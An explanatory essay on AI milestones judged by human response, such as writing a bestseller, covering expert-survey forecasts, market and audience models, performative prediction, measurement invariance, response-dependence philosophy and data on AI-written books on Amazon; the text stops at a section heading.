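# AI capability measures that depend on human response, and how AI-generated work changes them

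## Which AI milestones depend on how people respond

Capability measures for artificial intelligence (AI) systems include benchmark tests, competitions, and lists of feats that no machine has yet performed. Many of these measures apply a fixed standard, such as whether a proof is valid, a program passes its tests, or an answer matches the known solution to a competition problem. Others depend on how people respond. An AI system has written a bestseller only if enough people buy the book, and it is persuasive only if people change their minds after hearing from it.

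A reception measure scores ability by people's responses to the output, such as purchases, votes, clicks or changed opinions. Reception measures often appear as milestones, which are stated achievements whose first occurrence people take as a sign of AI progress. One example is "AI writes a bestselling novel". Since 2016, AI researchers have been estimating when this will happen.

A measure of AI ability based on how people respond depends partly on how earlier AI systems have changed the market and the audience. A proof that was correct in 2016 is still correct, but a novel that would have sold 5,000 copies a week then may sell more or fewer now, because readers have different books to choose from, some of them written by AI, and feel differently about machines that write.

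### The common reception measures

The *New York Times* best-seller list ranks books by the weekly sales that booksellers report, and the newspaper's staff decide which sales count. The list has a fixed number of places, so a novel's chance of appearing depends on what else is on sale that week. The US Top 40 is the upper part of the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly song chart that combines streams, radio play and sales using a formula that Billboard has revised more than once. AI-made works have already reached some charts.

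Researchers measure persuasion more directly. They have people talk with an AI system about a political or factual claim, ask how much they agree with the claim on a scale from 0 to 100, and compare their answers with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The score is the difference between the two groups' average answers. Companies that run chatbots and music services instead measure engagement, which is how long people stay and how often they come back.

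In a preference vote, a person reads two anonymous answers to the same request and picks the better one. A statistical model turns many thousands of votes into a rating for each AI system. Because every vote is a comparison, a system's rating makes sense only relative to the other systems being compared.

Passing as human is the oldest of these tests. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The machine does well when judges guess wrong, and a judge who reads chatbot prose every day may guess differently from one who has never read any.

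### How the Expert Survey words its milestones

The longest record of forecasts about such milestones comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a questionnaire for researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 waves and gives the full wording of each task. The 2023 wave had 2,778 participants, who each estimated when AI would be able to do four of the 39 tasks. This gave around 250 estimates per task.

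The researchers surveyed had to say when each task would become "feasible", defined as the point when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it" in under a year, whether or not any lab would want to. One task is to write fiction, long or short, that is "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list". Another is to produce a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40", which the system must deliver as a finished audio file.

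Other items on the same list have an answer key, or something close to one, and several fall in between:

| Task in the survey | What settles success |
|---|---|
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | Known solutions |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | Validity of the proof, then the judgement of referees |
| Win the World Series of Poker | The rules of the game, against whoever enters |
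| Read a text aloud like a voice actor | Whether an expert listener can tell the difference |
| Imitate a new song by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift | Whether experienced listeners can tell the difference |
| Write a US Top 40 song | Listeners, radio stations, rival songs and chart rules |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | Book buyers, rival books and list rules |

Even the item on telephone banking has a reception measure inside it, since the machine must not annoy customers more than human staff do.

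The words "good enough" make the bestseller item hypothetical, so no AI system has to publish a book. Respondents judge whether an imagined book would sell, and the answer depends on whether the imagined buyers know that a machine wrote it. Grace and colleagues addressed this kind of problem elsewhere in the questionnaire. In the question about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they told respondents to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. They also told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and repeated both instructions in the question about automating whole occupations.

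In their account of the 39 separate tasks, Grace and colleagues give only the definition of "feasible", without either instruction. Under that definition, the forecast doesn't depend on whether a laboratory chooses to build the system, but it still depends on whether readers choose the book. A respondent who expected the public to shun machine-written novels could reasonably pick a late date, one who thought only about the quality of the prose could pick an early one, and both would have answered the question as described. Oddly, a respondent should discount any preference for human authors when writing a bestseller is covered by "every task" in the general question, but nothing tells them to do so when it is a separate task.

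### How the bestseller forecast moved

Some published figures from the 2016 survey give 2049 as the year by which AI would have even odds of being able to write a bestseller, and others give 2059. Both come from the same 27 answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference. It reports a separate 2019 survey of AI researchers and reanalyses the 2016 answers for comparison.

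Each respondent in these surveys supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Some researchers name the years in which a task reaches 10%, 50% and 90% probability, and others give probabilities for three set dates. The analysts fit a smooth rising curve to the three points, a cumulative gamma distribution F(t; k, θ), with one parameter k for its shape and another θ for its scale. They then have to merge the individual curves into one, and there are two ways to do it:

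- Mean probabilities: average the n curves at each date, so that the group's curve is (1/n) × Σ F(t; kᵢ, θᵢ).
- Median parameters: take the median of the k values and the median of the θ values, and draw the single curve F(t; median k, median θ).

The 2016 survey averaged the curves, which gives 2049. The median parameters, which Zhang and colleagues preferred partly because outliers affect them less, give 2059.

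| Survey and method | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, mean probabilities | 2030.4 | 2049.5 | 2088.8 |
| 2016, median parameters | 2043.6 | 2058.8 | 2079.0 |
| 2019, mean probabilities | 2027.0 | 2034.8 | 2067.3 |
| 2019, median parameters | 2028.6 | 2034.1 | 2041.6 |

Averaging the forecasters' curves preserves their disagreement, which was wide in 2016. Among the 12 researchers who gave probabilities for set dates, the median estimate was a 1% chance of success within ten years, while the most optimistic quarter gave 41% or more. Optimists raise the averaged curve at early dates and pessimists lower it at later ones, so it is flatter than the median curve and reaches 50% at a different date. For 2019, both methods give a date of about 2034. The drop from 2016 to 2019 is therefore about 15 years by one method and 25 by the other, and nearly all of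 that difference comes from how the analysts combined the 2016 answers.

The statistical support for the drop is weak. The 2019 figure comes from 35 researchers, and the two main tests that Zhang and colleagues ran on the bestseller item gave p-values of 0.055 and 0.074, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. They also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, but only one of them had dated the bestseller item both times, and that person's estimate rose from 50 years ahead to 70.

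The wording also changed. Zhang and colleagues asked when AI would write a novel that "reaches" the list, and they replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public" so that anyone could check whether the event had happened. They consider this a harder standard, since nobody can achieve what is not feasible, and conclude that an earlier predicted date must therefore reflect a real change of mind. This argument is sound for most milestones. When DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020, it plainly had the ability in question. The argument is weaker for a bestseller list, because a novel can reach the list through a famous publisher's promotion or public curiosity about a book by a machine. Such a novel would meet the 2019 wording without being "good enough" in the sense that the 2016 respondents probably had in mind.

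Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast moved earlier again. Respondents gave earlier dates for 21 of the 32 tasks common to both waves, including the bestseller, and later dates for 11, with an average shift of one year. In the appendix, Grace and colleagues compare the two waves by a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme answers, for researchers who named years for set probabilities. By that measure, the bestseller moved about six years closer (confidence interval 2.4 to 9.7 years, p = 0.004), the largest shift of any repeated task. Respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least even odds within ten years. Those six are long-range items such as wiring a house or proving publishable theorems. The bestseller is not among them, so its 2023 date was 2033 or earlier. It is an exception to the longer trend, because 15 of the 18 tasks compared with 2016 had moved later.

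In 2024, 1,580 researchers took part in the survey wave. The phrase "sooner than we thought" in the full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* refers to advanced AI in general, not novels.

All of these dates record what researchers once expected, and they depend on how the question was asked. In 2023, researchers who gave probabilities for set years put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who named years for set probabilities put it 17 years away. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces a report by Tom Adamczewski that works through such choices using the same data. Grace and colleagues also warn that AI experts may lack knowledge of the non-technical factors that shape events. This matters more for a forecast about book sales, where someone who works in publishing might do better, than for one about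 theorem-proving. Yet the respondents' mathematics forecast was decades too late. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel some 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and AI systems have since solved such problems.

### Three readings of "good enough"

If a laboratory announced that its latest system had written a novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list, the claim could mean at least three things.

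The milestone could refer to this year's bestseller list. The novel would go on sale now, with its real authorship disclosed, and would have to outsell the books currently in shops. This reading is the easiest to check, and the 2019 wording comes close to it.

The bestseller list could mean the list from the year the question was written. The novel would then have to outsell that year's books among that year's readers. The mathematics item works this way, since it refers to journals "today". The bestseller item has no date, and AI Impacts reused the same text in each wave, so a respondent who assumed it meant "today" in 2022 had a different list in mind from one who assumed the same in 2023. Nobody can directly test a novel against a past year's list, because that would require keeping the audience unchanged as the world changes.

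It could instead mean any list, with authorship hidden. The milestone would then depend on whether enough readers would buy the book if they believed a person had written it. This reading is closest to the spirit of the jury-service instruction, although that instruction does not cover the item.

Some invented numbers show how far the readings can diverge. Suppose the lowest place on the list required 5,000 sales in a week in the year of the question and requires 7,000 this year. A quiet family saga by an AI system would sell 8,000 copies in its best week if nobody knew its origin, and 6,000 in either year if the cover named the machine. It passes if authorship is hidden, but if authorship is disclosed it passes only against the older list. A clumsy thriller by another system would sell 3,000 copies under an invented human name and 9,000 as "the first novel by a machine", because newspapers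 would cover it. It fails if authorship is hidden but makes this year's list if authorship is disclosed, so someone judging by this year's list alone would conclude that the thriller's system is the better novelist.

Zhang and colleagues chose an event that anyone can look up, but it also depends on the publisher, the publicity and the competition. Grace and colleagues stayed closer to the quality of the writing, but no public record can show whether their milestone has been reached. Zhang and colleagues note that some milestones may already be feasible without anyone having tried them, and a hypothetical bestseller could remain feasible but untried indefinitely.

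Newer forecasting projects have the same difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes "Pulitzer Prize-worthy novels" in its scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave that scenario a 23% chance, though one commenter argues that this misreports what the panel answered. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the institute asked panelists in April and May 2026 for timelines to a "rapid AI progress" scenario. The "prize-worthy" criterion relies on the judgment of a jury instead of book buyers, but it doesn't specify which year's novels the jury would compare or whether the jurors would know if a person or an AI had written the novel they were judging.

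## Theory: how a score can change while the AI stays the same

Writing a score as a function of everything it depends on separates the reasons why an unchanged novel can sell differently from one year to the next:

S = f(w, R, A, C)

Here w is the work, R is the set of rival works, A is the audience, and C stands for the rules and the method of counting. A reception measure depends on all four, so there are four ways for it to change while the work stays the same:

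- A competition effect comes from a change in the number or quality of rival works. A thriller slips down the chart because forty other thrillers came out that week.
- An audience effect comes from a change in the people responding: their skill at spotting AI, their trust, or their tastes. Readers who have tired of a chatbot's favourite phrases give up on the book sooner.
- A rule effect comes from new rules on what a shop or chart will list, recommend or count. If a chart bars AI-made songs, such a song scores zero however many people play it.
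- A counting effect arises when some of the recorded responses do not come from people. Automated accounts that stream a song raise its play count although nobody hears it.

The effect of one input is the change in score when that input changes and the others keep their earlier values. The competition effect, for example, is f(w, R₁, A₀, C₀) − f(w, R₀, A₀, C₀), where 0 marks the earlier date and 1 the later one. The separate effects need not add up to the total change, because one change can cancel the effect of another. If a shop removes every machine-written book, publishing more of them adds no competition there.

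In persuasion tests the work is a conversation, and an unchanged chatbot responds differently to someone who argues back than to someone who listens quietly, so w here has to stand for the system's way of responding rather than a fixed text.

### More books for the same 25 places

Suppose each book has a single quality score drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and a list takes the best 25. Among n books, the expected number with quality above q is n × (1 − Φ(q)), where Φ(q) is the share of the curve below q. With 1,000 books, the list takes the top 2.5%, so a book needs a score of about 1.96 to make the list.

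A threefold rise in the number of books is realistic. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that monthly ebook releases on Amazon nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. The effect of such a rise on the list depends on what the new books are like.

| Books competing | Quality needed for 25th place | Rank of a book at 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.96 | about 15th |
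| 3,000 from the same distribution | 2.39 | about 43rd |
| 1,000, plus 2,000 that average 1 lower | 2.01 | about 16th |
| 1,000, plus 2,000 that average 1 lower and have a standard deviation of 1.5 | 2.52 | about 48th |

If the newcomers are as good as the existing books, a book at 2.2 drops off the list even though its text hasn't changed. If they average one standard deviation lower, the book stays on. But if they are worse on average and also more variable, the cutoff rises to 2.52, higher than if they were as good as the existing books, because a few of them are exceptional.

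The bar cannot fall in these examples because the new books join the existing ones, but it can fall if the whole distribution changes. Reimers and Waldfogel compare 200,000 books drawn from a standard normal distribution with a later million drawn from one whose average is half a standard deviation lower. Quality drops at every percentile, but they point out that the book at a given rank can still be better than before, because there are so many more attempts. By the normal curve, the 2,000th-best book improves from 2.33 to 2.38, while the 25th-best gets worse, from 3.66 to 3.56. Quality falls at ranks down to roughly 700th place and rises beyond it, so the same influx could help a reader who browses deep in the catalogue and make a short bestseller list slightly easier to reach.

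Sales and quality can also move in opposite directions. Reimers and Waldfogel use a standard model of consumer choice called the logit, in which a book's sales are

qⱼ = M × exp(δⱼ) / (1 + Σ exp(δₖ))

M is the number of potential purchases, δⱼ is the quality of book j, the sum runs over all the books on sale, and the 1 represents buying nothing. Each new book increases the denominator, which lowers the sales of every existing book.

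If there are a million potential purchases a week, and the qualities are scaled so that half of those purchases happen when 1,000 books are on sale, the 25th-placed book sells about 2,150 copies. With 3,000 books from the same distribution, total sales rise from 500,000 to 750,000, but three times as many books share them, and 25th place takes only about 1,660 copies. Sales of the book with quality 2.2 fall from about 2,740 copies to 1,370. The quality needed to reach the list has risen from 1.96 to 2.39, but someone who looked only at the 25th book's sales would conclude that the list had become easier to reach.

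The sales needed for 25th place would rise if fewer than about 27% of the potential purchases happened before the new books arrived, because the new books would then bring in enough extra buyers. The plain logit also assumes that new books take sales from all existing books in equal proportion, so a wave of travel guides takes the same share of sales from a family saga as from other travel guides. For their own estimates, Reimers and Waldfogel use a nested logit, in which products in the same group compete more closely.

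In the model, different measures of saturation can also give very different results. Saturation means that AI-generated works make up a large share of what is on offer or of what people encounter. Suppose AI systems wrote all 2,000 of the newcomers that average one standard deviation lower, with the ordinary spread. These books would make up two thirds of the books on sale, about 42% of the copies sold, and only two or three of the 25 books on the list.

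Reimers and Waldfogel define "quality" in this model as "whatever induces people to buy books", which includes readers' attitudes as well as the text. If readers come to distrust machine-written novels, δ falls for those novels even though the prose is the same. Estimates of δ from sales therefore cannot distinguish a weaker book from readers who are less willing to buy it.

### Luck and imitation in the Music Lab

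In the logit model, two books of equal quality always have equal expected sales. Cultural markets have been less orderly than that since well before AI. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran the same market several times to see how often the same songs would win.

The researchers built a website called Music Lab, which offered 48 songs by little-known bands. To keep the songs unfamiliar, they left out any band that had played more than 15 concerts in the previous 30 days or had 30,000 or more hits on its web page. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of them from a website popular with American teenagers. A visitor chose a song, listened to it, rated it from one to five stars and then decided whether to download it.

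The site assigned a fifth of the visitors at random to an independent condition, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. Visitors to a world also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero, so each world was a separate run of the same market. In the first of two experiments, with 7,149 people, each visitor saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, with 7,192 people, visitors to the worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded songs at the top.

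Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its share of all downloads. They measured its unpredictability by the average difference in that share between pairs of worlds. Some difference would arise by chance alone, because each world in the first experiment produced only about 830 downloads, or 17 per song. As a baseline, they split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and measured how much the halves differed.

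Success was less predictable in the eight worlds than between the random halves. It was also more unequal in every world than in the independent group, with popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. This held in both experiments (p < 0.01 in the first, p < 0.001 in the second). When quality is measured by popularity in the independent group, the best songs rarely did badly, the worst rarely did well, and those in between could end up almost anywhere.

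Inequality and unpredictability were both greater in the second experiment, which Salganik and colleagues attribute to the more prominent display of download counts. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference between the worlds and the independent group, because the participants also changed. The researchers recruited through different parts of the same website for the two experiments, and women made up 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second. They doubt that this mattered much, but they cannot rule it out because they assigned people at random only within each experiment.

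Because the eight worlds had the same songs, the same rules and interchangeable audiences, f(w, R, A, C) should give a range of possible scores rather than a single number. One hit or flop is therefore weak evidence of a work's quality. Milestones are especially vulnerable to luck because they record a first occurrence. Suppose a middling novel has a 1 in 500 chance of becoming a bestseller, independently of other novels. A system that publishes 2,000 such novels has a 98% chance of at least one bestseller, while a human novelist of the same standard who writes ten has a 2% chance.

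False counts can also create real popularity. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes an experiment in which 12,207 people used a similar music site where the researchers had inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order. A counting effect can therefore outlast the false responses that caused it. If automated accounts push a song up a chart, the real listeners who find it there remain after the fake plays are deleted.

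### Predictions that change what they predict

A download count that influences later downloads is one example of a measure that changes what it measures. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in machine learning systems that predict what people will do. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, if a bank charges a customer a higher interest rate because it expects them to default, the higher rate makes default more likely.

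Ordinary machine learning theory judges a model on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results when someone deploys the model with settings θ. The model's expected error on its own consequences is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here the loss ℓ measures error on one observation Z. Because θ appears twice, a model can lower its error by predicting people better or by making them easier to predict.

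"Performative Prediction" illustrates this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a music service. Suppose songs come in two styles, x = +1 and x = −1. The service predicts that a listener will finish a song with probability ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is listeners' own preference for the first style and ε is the influence of the prediction, which arises because the service promotes songs it predicts people will finish. Let μ and ε both be 0.2.

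Without the service's influence, listeners would finish 70% of songs in the first style, so the service starts by predicting 70%. It promotes the style accordingly, and the rate rises to 74%. After retraining on the new data, the service predicts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. The prediction and the outcome converge to 75%, where θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces would not change it.

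The stable model does not have the lowest error. That belongs to the performative optimum, where θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33.

| Model | Predicted rate, first style | Actual rate, first style | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence on listeners | 70% | 70% | 0.2100 |
| Performatively stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Performatively optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model overstates how often people finish these songs, yet its average error is lower because the listeners have become more alike. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) splits such changes into learning (fitting current conditions better) and steering (moving people towards conditions that suit the model). Switching from the stable model to the optimal one would raise the service's error on the existing listeners from 0.1875 to 0.1944, but the change in the listeners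 then lowers it to 0.1833. All of the improvement comes from steering, and an evaluator who saw only the final error would credit the service with understanding its audience better.

Retraining does not always converge, but Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if ε < γ/β. Here, ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how strongly the loss gradient reacts to changes in the data. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extended the theory to models with strong influence. He proved that suitably regularized retraining converges to the direction of a "stable signal" whenever a nonzero one exists, however large the model's influence is relative to that signal. The analysis also covers language models that train on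 model-generated text.

A prediction can also influence people in a way that makes it wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner contrast video recommendations, which tend to come true because people watch what the service shows them, with traffic forecasts, which can turn out wrong when drivers all switch to the road forecast to be quiet. AI writing could have either kind of effect, since readers may grow used to a style they meet everywhere, or they may learn to recognise it and lose patience.

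The theory covers only part of the audience effect. In its basic form, it assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. Perdomo and colleagues chose this restriction because researchers who allow for every possible source of change have struggled to agree on even a common objective. But readers in 2026 have spent years with chatbots from many companies, and they would probably respond differently to an unchanged 2023 model than readers did when it was released. To explain that difference, D would have to depend on the date and on everyone else's models as well as on θ.

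### Comparing scores across years

Psychologists have a long-standing version of the same problem. If teenagers in 2026 score lower on a 1960 vocabulary test than teenagers did in 1960, they may know fewer words, or the test may contain words that have gone out of use. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has a condition for telling when such scores are comparable, called measurement invariance:

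P(X | η, g) = P(X | η)

X is the observed score, η is the underlying ability, and g is the group or year. The condition holds if people of equal ability have the same chances of each score in every group. For many tests, psychologists use a simpler linear version:

X = τ + λη + error

The intercept τ is the expected score when ability η is zero, and the loading λ is the number of points that one unit of ability adds. If λ is the same in every group, the test has metric invariance. If τ is also the same, the test has scalar invariance. Comparing average scores across groups or years requires scalar invariance.

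In a reception measure, the AI system is the test-taker and the audience is part of the test. Suppose readers rate stories out of ten. In 2023, τ is 5 and λ is 1, so a system with ability 2 averages 7 points. By 2026, readers have become more suspicious and τ has dropped to 4, while λ is still 1, so a better system, with ability 2.5, averages only 6.5. An anchor item, an unchanged story shown in every round, would reveal the drop in τ.

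If only τ has changed, and by the same amount for every story, the measured gap between two systems in the same year is still correct. If readers have also begun to skim, λ might drop to 0.5, and a one-point gap in ability would be measured as half a point. If readers distrust only machine-written prose, τ drops for AI systems but not for human authors, so comparing the two reflects readers' trust as well as the quality of the writing, even when both are scored on the same day.

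The equations assume that η exists independently of anyone's response. This is plausible for vocabulary, since whether a person knows a word doesn't depend on what the examiner thinks. It is harder to say what funniness or persuasiveness would be if nobody ever laughed or changed their mind.

### Whose responses count

Philosophers call properties of this sort response-dependent, a term Mark Johnston introduced in 1989. *Response-Dependence Theories* (Pettit 2005) gives the usual pattern, in which a thing is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. This pattern doesn't distinguish redness from squareness, since a square tile also looks square under normal conditions. *Response-Dependence* (Yates 2008), drawing on Crispin Wright, explains that the difference is the direction of dependence. People judge the tile to be square because it already is, whereas their judgments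 help to determine which things are red. The validity of a proof is like squareness, since referees can only recognise it or miss it. The funniness of a story is more like redness, because people's responses help to determine it.

The pattern is empty unless someone specifies the responders and the conditions independently. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, points out that even squareness would count as response-dependent if the responders could be imaginary beings who detect squares perfectly. It is equally empty to say that an argument is persuasive because it would persuade anyone who responds properly to persuasive arguments. The Expert Survey's bestseller item specifies real responders, the people who buy books, but no date.

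The date matters because responders change. Yates considers an operation that swaps everyone's experiences of red and green overnight. If red is whatever looks red to normal people, then grass is red the next morning, although the grass hasn't changed. The standard remedy is to define red as what looks red to normal observers as they actually are. Philosophers call this rigidification, and Yates credits it to Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone. Strictly, "actually" only distinguishes the real world from imaginary ones, and an operation performed tomorrow would still take place in the real world, so the definition must also fix a time. In *Naming the Colours*, Lewis fixes the time for normal viewing conditions by tying them to "actuality and nowadays and hereabouts".

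Suppose an AI system writes a novel in 2026 that hardly anyone can finish, but readers in 2046 love it. Something similar happened to *Moby-Dick*, which sold poorly in Herman Melville's lifetime and became a classic in the twentieth century.

If an enjoyable book is one that pleases readers as they are in 2026, the novel will never be enjoyable, even if many people enjoy it in 2046. If it is one that pleases whoever is alive at the time, the novel becomes enjoyable in 2046 with its text unchanged. Under this second definition, the system that wrote it would in 2046 gain the ability to write enjoyable novels, perhaps long after it had been switched off.

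In *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, López de Sa (2006) accepts that for light evaluative words such as "funny", the property changes with the audience. He argues that if people's sense of humour had been completely different, *The Simpsons* would not have been funny, and hardly anyone would insist that it was funny but that nobody could tell. He extends the argument to moral goodness, where it meets more resistance. Yates quotes Simon Blackburn's reply that if everyone came to approve of cruelty to animals, cruelty would not become permissible; people would just have become worse. Few would say that readers become worse when they come to enjoy a strange novel.

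Peter Railton instead names the population as part of the property, an alternative Yates also describes. Railton imagines a future in which people reproduce by cloning and attach no importance to kinship. Ed shares a taxi with Ethan, who is unknowingly his genetic twin, and with Bill, whose conversation he would find more fulfilling. Talking to Ethan might be better by present attitudes, but talking to Bill is better for Ed. Railton concludes that "good" works like "bitter", since the same food can be bitter to one person and sweet to another.

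This view handles the novel well. The book is enjoyable for readers of 2046 and not for readers of 2026, and both statements are true in both years, so the book doesn't have to change and neither group has to be mistaken. The drawback is that when one person calls the book gripping and another calls it dull, they no longer disagree if they have different populations in mind. Sean Holland raises a similar objection to fixing moral words to each community's own responses. The objection is serious in that case, because people on opposite sides of a moral dispute do seem to contradict each other. It seems harmless for book sales, because anyone who claims that an AI system can write a bestseller just has to say for which readers.

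Vallentyne argues that once the responders, their world and their time are all fixed, a property no longer varies with people's responses. The responses only help to identify some underlying attribute, much as "the clear stuff in rivers" identifies H₂O. On this view, "enjoyable for readers of 2016" refers to whatever features of a text pleased those readers, and whether a new novel has those features doesn't depend on what later readers think. A standard based on readers from a fixed date can therefore stay the same for decades, which suits a record of AI progress. It is the wrong standard for judging how much an AI system could sway voters next month, because that depends on how those voters would respond.

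Vallentyne's argument assumes that people respond to a thing's own attributes, not to chance or their surroundings. This assumption can fail badly. In the Music Lab results, similar listeners gave the same songs different market shares in eight worlds. Specifying the readers and the year would therefore not determine a novel's sales. A full definition of the bestseller milestone would also have to state what the readers know about the author, whether they can see what other people are buying, and how probable success must be before it counts as an ability.

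## Sales records: AI-written books on Amazon, 2020 to 2026

Amazon has about two thirds of the world's ebook market, and its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, lets anyone sell a book without an editor's approval. If AI-written books are making it harder for other books to sell, the effect should appear on Amazon before it appears on the *New York Times* list. Two research teams have looked for this effect.

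Reimers and Waldfogel, whose model of rank and quality appears in the previous section, counted new ebooks in all 30 of Amazon's categories from 2020 to 2025 and measured how many readers rated them. A team led from Stony Brook University tracked the daily sales of 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. Rogelberg interviewed two of the team's members, Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon, in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (2026).

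### How many new books there are

Reimers and Waldfogel counted new English-language ebooks by searching Amazon for each category and month and recording the number of results it reported. Amazon rounds large totals, the largest to the nearest 10,000, so for the seven biggest categories they added up the totals of 148 subcategories. The count stayed near 100,000 books a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Growth was fastest in nonfiction. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022. The increase was 5.3 times for self-help and 3.1 times for romance.

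Amazon disputes this growth, according to a report by Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* quoted on FlowingData, a website about statistics. Amazon said its internal figures did not show that level of growth, but would not share them. The search method could exaggerate growth because it finds only books that are still listed. It would miss any title from 2021 that the author or Amazon had since withdrawn, while a title from late 2025 had little time to disappear. Nobody outside Amazon can tell how many books this affects.

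International Standard Book Number (ISBN) registrations offer a partial check. Each ISBN identifies one edition of a book. Publishers Weekly's *Book output topped 4 million in 2025* (2026) gives the US totals, which the company Bowker compiles.

| Year | New ebooks, Amazon search | Change | Self-published ISBNs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | | 2.46 million | |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | +37% | 2.64 million | +7% |
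| 2024 | 1.84 million | +5% | 2.55 million | −3% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | +67% | 3.53 million | +39% |

Both series slowed in 2024 and jumped in 2025, but ISBNs rose much less over the whole period. The two series also measure different things, since many ebooks have no ISBN, as the publishing journalist Jane Friedman points out in *Book output tops 4 million in 2025 in the US*, while a novel sold as a hardback, a paperback and an ebook needs three. Bowker's Andrew Kovacs told Publishers Weekly that the ease of publishing in several formats and new tools for writing and marketing books were among the reasons for the 2025 rise. Travel and self-help were among the six categories that made up more than half of the increase, which fits the Amazon count.

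Copyright registrations were only slightly higher in 2024 than in 2020, so someone relying on them alone would have seen no sign of an influx until 2025.

### How many of them contain AI text

An AI detector is software that estimates how much of a text a machine wrote. Both teams used the one sold by Pangram Labs. Reimers and Waldfogel ran it on the 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books and counted a book as AI if the detector did not label its preview fully human. Only about 5% of previews were a mixture of human and AI text. The Stony Brook team submitted whole novels, chapter by chapter. The detector divides each chapter into short windows, and the team recorded the percentage of each novel's windows that were not labelled human-written. They described a novel as having substantial AI text if that figure was above 25%.

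In the previews, the detected AI share of new releases rose from almost nothing in 2022 to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025. The full-year averages are lower because the share rose throughout.

| Year | Detected AI share | AI share implied by growth | Books without detected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23.1% | 26.8% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 33.6% | 30.1% | 1.22 million |
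| 2025 | 52.7% | 58.1% | 1.45 million |

The implied share is a check that Reimers and Waldfogel devised, applied here to yearly totals. It counts every release above the 2022 level as an AI book, so the share for 2025 is (3.08 − 1.29) / 3.08, or about 58%. They take the close match between the two columns as a sign that the detector is accurate. The match does support the detector, but the columns could also agree if some established authors had stopped publishing and the detector had missed some AI books, since the two errors could cancel out.

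In Pangram's own tests on 566,745 texts, the version of its detector that the Stony Brook team used wrongly flagged 0.04% of human-written texts and missed 0.14% of AI-written ones. If those rates applied to whole novels, the detector would have wrongly flagged about five of the human-written novels in the sample, far fewer than the 2,880 novels it classed as having substantial AI text.

Small errors matter more for the novels classed as having no AI text, because a single flagged window disqualifies a book. Suppose a novel has 200 windows, each with an independent 0.04% chance of being wrongly flagged. The chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9996²⁰⁰, or about 8%, while the chance of passing the 25% threshold by accident is practically zero. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since an author whose style causes a false flag on one page will probably cause another on the next.

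Reimers and Waldfogel have better evidence on false positives than the company's tests, because 9,923 of the books in their sample came out between 2020 and 2022, when very little AI-written prose was on sale. The detector flagged almost none of them. This doesn't show whether it wrongly flags writers who have since picked up a chatbot's phrasing, or how many AI-written books it misses. Authors have good reason to disguise AI-written books, since the publisher Hachette withdrew the novel *Shy Girl* over suspected AI use that its author denied. Any AI-written book that the detector misses would be counted in the comparison group of human-written books.

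Relying on a 1,000-word preview also causes errors, because a book with a carefully written opening and a generated remainder counts as human. Neither measure separates generated text from text heavily edited with AI. Amazon's rules do, requiring authors to disclose generated text but not AI assistance, but Amazon does not share these disclosures with customers.

### Fewer readers per AI book

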